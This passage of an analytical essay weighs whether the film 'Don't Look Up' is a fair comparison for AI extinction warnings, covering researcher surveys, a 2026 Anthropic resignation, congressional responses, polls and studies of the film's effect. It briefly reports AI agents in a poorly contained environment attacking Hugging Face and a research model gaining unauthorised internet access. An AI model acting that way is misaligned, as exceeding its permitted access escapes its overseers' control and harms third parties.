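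The usual answer is that people should not build dangerous AI. Shapira follows Yudkowsky, who wants an international treaty to prevent any country or company from creating the next, more dangerous AI on its own, and an emergency stop that the world could use if the situation got out of control. This reminded Sirota of the Cold War telephone line between Washington and Moscow. He was most frightened that companies were building these systems without making an off switch a priority, though he acknowledged the argument that a superintelligence could get around one.

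A comet will kill everyone if nobody acts, whereas AI would pose no danger if everyone refrained from developing it. This difference also makes Tegmark's 10 per cent harder to interpret. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the probability of an asteroid impact is the chance that it hits if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of making them useful.

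The astronomers' plan is also less workable than it looks. Amy Mainzer, the film's scientific consultant, wanted the characters to have four or five years, but McKay kept it to six months for the drama. Schilling calculated that stopping a nine-kilometre comet with six months' notice, allowing three months to build the hardware and two to fly it out, would take at least 1,100 nuclear warheads and about as many launches of the Falcon Heavy, one of the most powerful rockets in service. With five years' notice, he thought a global effort would have a reasonable chance. Real astronomers in Dibiasky's position would be about as far from having a working plan as people who worry about AI are, and preparations would have needed to start years earlier.

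### Villains and incentives

Some people who fear AI dislike the comparison because they think the film gives a false account of how disasters happen. The same Effective Altruism Forum reviewer wanted fiction about extinction to avoid easy villains, since people are more likely to fail because they cannot coordinate than because they are wicked. McKay had managed this in *The Big Short*, his film about the 2008 financial crisis, in which bad incentives do most of the damage. The reviewer thought that he had wasted the chance here in order to say that billionaires are bad. (The reviewer also cried at one scene, and recommended the film to friends outside the movement.)

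Replacing Isherwell helps if he is the problem, but it changes very little if each AI company expects a rival to carry on. In that case, the remedy has to bind all the companies at once. The film isn't much help with that, because it takes place almost entirely in the United States and deals with the other space powers in a single failed launch.

Other viewers did see a coordination failure in the film. One of Alexander's readers called it a tragedy of the commons over attention, in which even the experts get drawn in and nobody is blameless. The LessWrong reviewer who divided the film in two thought most of the characters' failures followed naturally from their incentives, and that the heroes shared the blame. Both readings fit Mindy, who does a lot of harm without being a villain, much better than they fit Orlean's son.

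### People who see no comet

Others reject the comparison because they see no impending catastrophe. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* argued that being able to imagine something terrible does not mean it is about to happen. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) listed the ways technology was supposed to have destroyed civilisation by now, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and concluded that the demand for such apocalypses far exceeds the supply.

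President Orlean makes almost the same argument at her first meeting with the astronomers, when she complains about all the doomsday briefings she has sat through. That is a sensible reason to be sceptical at first and to ask for a second opinion on the orbit, as she does. Her mistake is to put the midterms first when NASA has already confirmed the danger. The argument also doesn't account for disasters that people may have prevented. A New York Times editorial that Mudd discusses cited the control of nuclear weapons after the war as a reason to think that society could restrain AI too.

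Philip Ball and the linguist Emily Bender blame AI companies for the story of dangerously clever AI. Ball complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are dangerous because they are so clever, and that journalists have let it set the terms of the debate. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball was dismayed by this reaction, which is the opposite of the breakfast show's in the film. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports Bender's version, which nearly reverses the film's slogan. She thinks the companies tell people to look over there so that they will not notice the environmental damage and exploited labour over here.

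David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs that the idea that the warnings were a publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He said the concerns went back decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he believed they were frightened of what they were building and wanted somebody to defuse the race. Ball's own history supports Krueger on the timing, since it mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

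The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to Coxon within a day or so with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which argues that nobody knows how to create a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea that AI will design its own successors, on which Tegmark's essay relies, as a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. One of his readers replied that the best models had scored no more than 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Such fast progress makes it difficult to be as sure as Newport that many key innovations are still missing, or that they will take long, though it does not prove that superintelligence is close.

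Newport does think the companies are dangerous. He wrote that OpenAI had that summer taken an ordinary kind of AI agent, added risky features, removed restrictions and run a large number of them in a poorly contained environment to do well on a hacking test, and that this led to attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He compared this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway, hoping one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expected more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, not extinction, and blamed it on the belief that humanity's fate depends on who builds superintelligence first. He did not expect people who believed that to reform themselves, so he wanted outside intervention. He argued that slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would leave most other kinds of AI research unaffected.

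## Where the two sides part and what the evidence shows

### Do AI researchers agree about the danger?

In the film, the astronomers put the chance of an impact at 99.78 per cent, and every competent person who checks the orbit gets the same answer. Tegmark claimed much less for AI, and his figure of 10 per cent came from only half of the researchers. His claim is defensible, but it depends on which question is used.

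Tegmark relied on a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which got answers from 738 researchers, about 17 per cent of those contacted. It asked some of them how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was about 5 per cent. It asked others how likely the same outcome was as a result of people being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was about 10 per cent. Half of the second group therefore gave a figure of 10 per cent or more, as Tegmark said, but fewer than half of the first group did. He left out that both questions also cover a future in which humans survive but permanently lose power.

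The second answer should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could ruin us. AI Impacts suggested in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the gap might just reflect which people got which question, as typical answers were close to the border between 5 and 10 per cent. That is a reason not to read much into either number. Other answers supported Tegmark's case more. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that an argument for an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement his essay relies on, was broadly correct. And 69 per cent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49 per cent in 2016.

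In October 2023, a larger survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so "half" fits only the top of that range. On the broader of the two 2022 questions, the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The astronomers' estimates in the film don't vary this widely.

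Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the framing of the survey's extinction questions, and to the attention that such scenarios take from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The 2023 survey included four versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the fourth, so the framing matters, but respondents' concern about extinction remained in every version.

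The results depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from the 2023 one. Before anyone had spoken, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. Someone who is often in such audiences could easily come to believe that the experts are unanimous.

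All these figures for researchers are from before most of the recent progress in AI. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but was still promising the results a year later. As recently as November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark when it put the question to 241 AI models. (The models' 10 per cent is not much of a second opinion, since they learned from what people wrote.)

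In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78 per cent of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. The concern may come before the knowledge, though, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, extinction was not the main answer. This does not contradict the other surveys, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. But it does count against the idea that university departments hold thousands of researchers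 who, like Dibiasky in the film, are alarmed above all about extinction.

The latest survey is more favourable to the people giving the warnings. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. People can support such a policy without expecting extinction.

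By July, 1,171 employees at AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI would outrun our ability to understand or control it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the automation of AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, and the statement doesn't mention extinction.

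The evidence on agreement favours the critics of the comet comparison, since AI researchers disagree more than astronomers who had all checked the same orbit would. But it counts just as strongly against the claim that only a fringe is worried, and a one in twenty chance of an asteroid impact would still be an emergency. A new survey with the 2023 wording and a good response rate could change this assessment. Tegmark would lose his main piece of evidence if most estimates fell below 1 per cent. If most were close together and well above 10 per cent, the researchers would look much more like the astronomers.

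### Has anyone ignored the warnings?

When Jean-Pierre laughed in 2023, the accusation that nobody was listening was easy to make. It became harder in September 2026.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in an X post that passed 150 million views. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that his warning was not a marketing stunt and that executives, if anything, toned down their fears for the press (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing by exaggerating how powerful its products were.

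Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the same week with his estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade. In the same post, which TheWrap quotes, he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

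People outside Anthropic gave similar warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

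By the following day, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) was criticising Congress for inaction. Two days after that, Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) described dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, calling for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill, written with a Republican, to make developers build in a "kill switch", much like the off switch Sirota had hoped for. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) adds that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator whose committee oversees the department with the government's AI safety researchers, talked on daytime television about legislation on "catastrophic risks".

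The most drastic proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders, for whom Sirota once worked, and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligence, and pause work on advanced models until a federal regulator had set safety rules. TheWrap reported that the two men introduced it the week before Coxon resigned, but Solender quotes Sanders saying afterwards that they would introduce it soon. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the bill a "profound mistake", arguing that China would carry on regardless. Tegmark had heard the same objection to a six-month pause.

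The people who could act quickly were much less impressed. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". President Trump said he had no such concerns. A few days later he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he allowed that the country could have guardrails. House Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had four working days left before the election, and the Speaker planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres.

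There were doubters on both sides. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually hurt their own credibility. But the same Democrat supported creating a select committee, partly so that someone else's staff would have to learn about AI.

The companies responded too. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the leading American laboratories to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it, according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. OpenAI had already announced a two-week halt to some of its training on 18 August, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation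 of the company's most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. BASH, the technology company in the film, never pauses. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume, and it acted after an incident of its own, so the second pause is better evidence that companies respond to accidents than that they respond to warnings.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans were uneasy about AI in general. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 and found that between 55 and 77 per cent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. One of the latest polls, in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), also found that people had little confidence in either party to manage AI. But general unease about AI is not the same as fear of extinction.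 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans worried about jobs, were hopeful about scientific advances, and wanted to slow AI down without stopping it.

Pollsters have also asked directly about extinction, and surprisingly many people see a risk. Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, the week after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results.

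| Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Very small or none | 22% |

In the same poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was good enough and that development should pause, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26 per cent shared Ball and Bender's view that the warnings are marketing.

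The news may have raised these numbers, but people were already afraid. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, almost a year earlier, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The essay describes a hypothetical person who reads that an expert puts the chance of human extinction at one in ten, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. Some respondents may be giving an answer that they don't act on or think much about. "Moderate" could also mean 2 per cent to one person and 40 per cent to another.

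The November midterms were a tougher test, because voters had to weigh AI against everything else. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but they talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. However, campaign groups that favoured safety did well, and the industry's did poorly. Democrats won both houses, which Transformer thought made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

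People have heard the warnings about AI, so the comparison is out of date if it means that nobody listens. It still holds as a description of how little those in power have done. Amodei called for a slowdown, which the administration rejected. Congress produced bills, but none had yet become a law that would restrain the leading companies. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) called this a struggle to turn warnings into action. This is also closer to the film's plot than the usual summary suggests, because Orlean accepts the warning and then fails once there is money to be made.

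The Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide better evidence. If it passes binding limits on the most advanced AI and the president signs them, the comparison with the film will be wrong about how politicians respond to the warnings, as well as about whether the warnings get attention. Another year of hearings without a law would make the comparison considerably stronger.

Coxon himself mentioned a different film, saying in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator.'" TheWrap's article on his resignation begins by crediting *Terminator 2* with the idea. Coxon was trying to convince people of the danger, which is the subject of *The Terminator*. *Don't Look Up* would not have helped him much with that, because it is about how people react to a danger that everybody in the film already knows is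 real.

### Does the comparison persuade anyone?

Researchers have studied whether the film helped its original cause, action on climate change. In *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, Merry and Payne analysed a nationally representative survey of 2,045 people from April and May 2022, a few months after the film's release. Viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the story, an experience known as "narrative transportation", held stronger pro-environmental attitudes. This was true of both Republicans and Democrats.

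The survey can't show whether being absorbed in the film made viewers care more about the climate or whether the concern came first. People who already care about the climate are more likely to be absorbed by a film about ignoring it, and people irritated by its politics are likely to focus on the jokes that don't work. The result also covers only the viewers the film worked on, so it doesn't show how the film affected the rest.

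In *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, Marshall and Lu reported less encouraging results. They work for Potential Energy, an organisation that campaigns on climate change, so they had reason to hope the film had helped. From a national survey with more than 2,700 responses, they concluded that the film had polarised people. Democrats who watched it became 1 per cent more supportive of immediate government action on the climate and independents 9 per cent more supportive, but Republicans became 15 per cent less supportive.

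Both results can be right. A few Republicans may have become absorbed in the film and cared more about the environment, while a larger number may have felt mocked by it. Little described this risk in her introduction to a set of commentaries on the film. The film satirises so many kinds of people that viewers may feel it is laughing at them, and those who miss the climate metaphor may feel left out of the joke. She also pointed out that audiences do not always like analogies that tell them how to respond. Little did not measure these effects, but her argument fits what Marshall and Lu found among Republicans.

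None of this is about AI, and no study seems to have tested whether telling people that they are living in *Don't Look Up* makes them take AI more seriously. Watching a two-hour film is also very different from reading its title in an argument, which gives the reader the accusation but no story to become absorbed in. The nearest evidence is the finding in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which appeared before September 2026, that prominent warnings had done little to increase interest in regulating AI.

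The evidence so far slightly favours the view that the comparison puts off the people it most needs to convince. It could do more damage with AI than it did with the climate, because Americans are not yet as divided over AI. In the Politico poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 per cent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. They were further apart on a pause, at 58 and 44 per cent. A campaigner who compares the government to President Orlean and its supporters to a crowd chanting "Don't look up" could widen that gap.

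An inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers could give people the same warning about AI, add the film comparison for a randomly chosen half, and then compare how worried the two groups were and what they wanted the government to do. They would need enough Republicans to measure the effect in each party separately. If the comparison moved both Republicans and Democrats towards action, and the effect lasted more than a few days, Tegmark's admirers would have been right to recommend it to newcomers.
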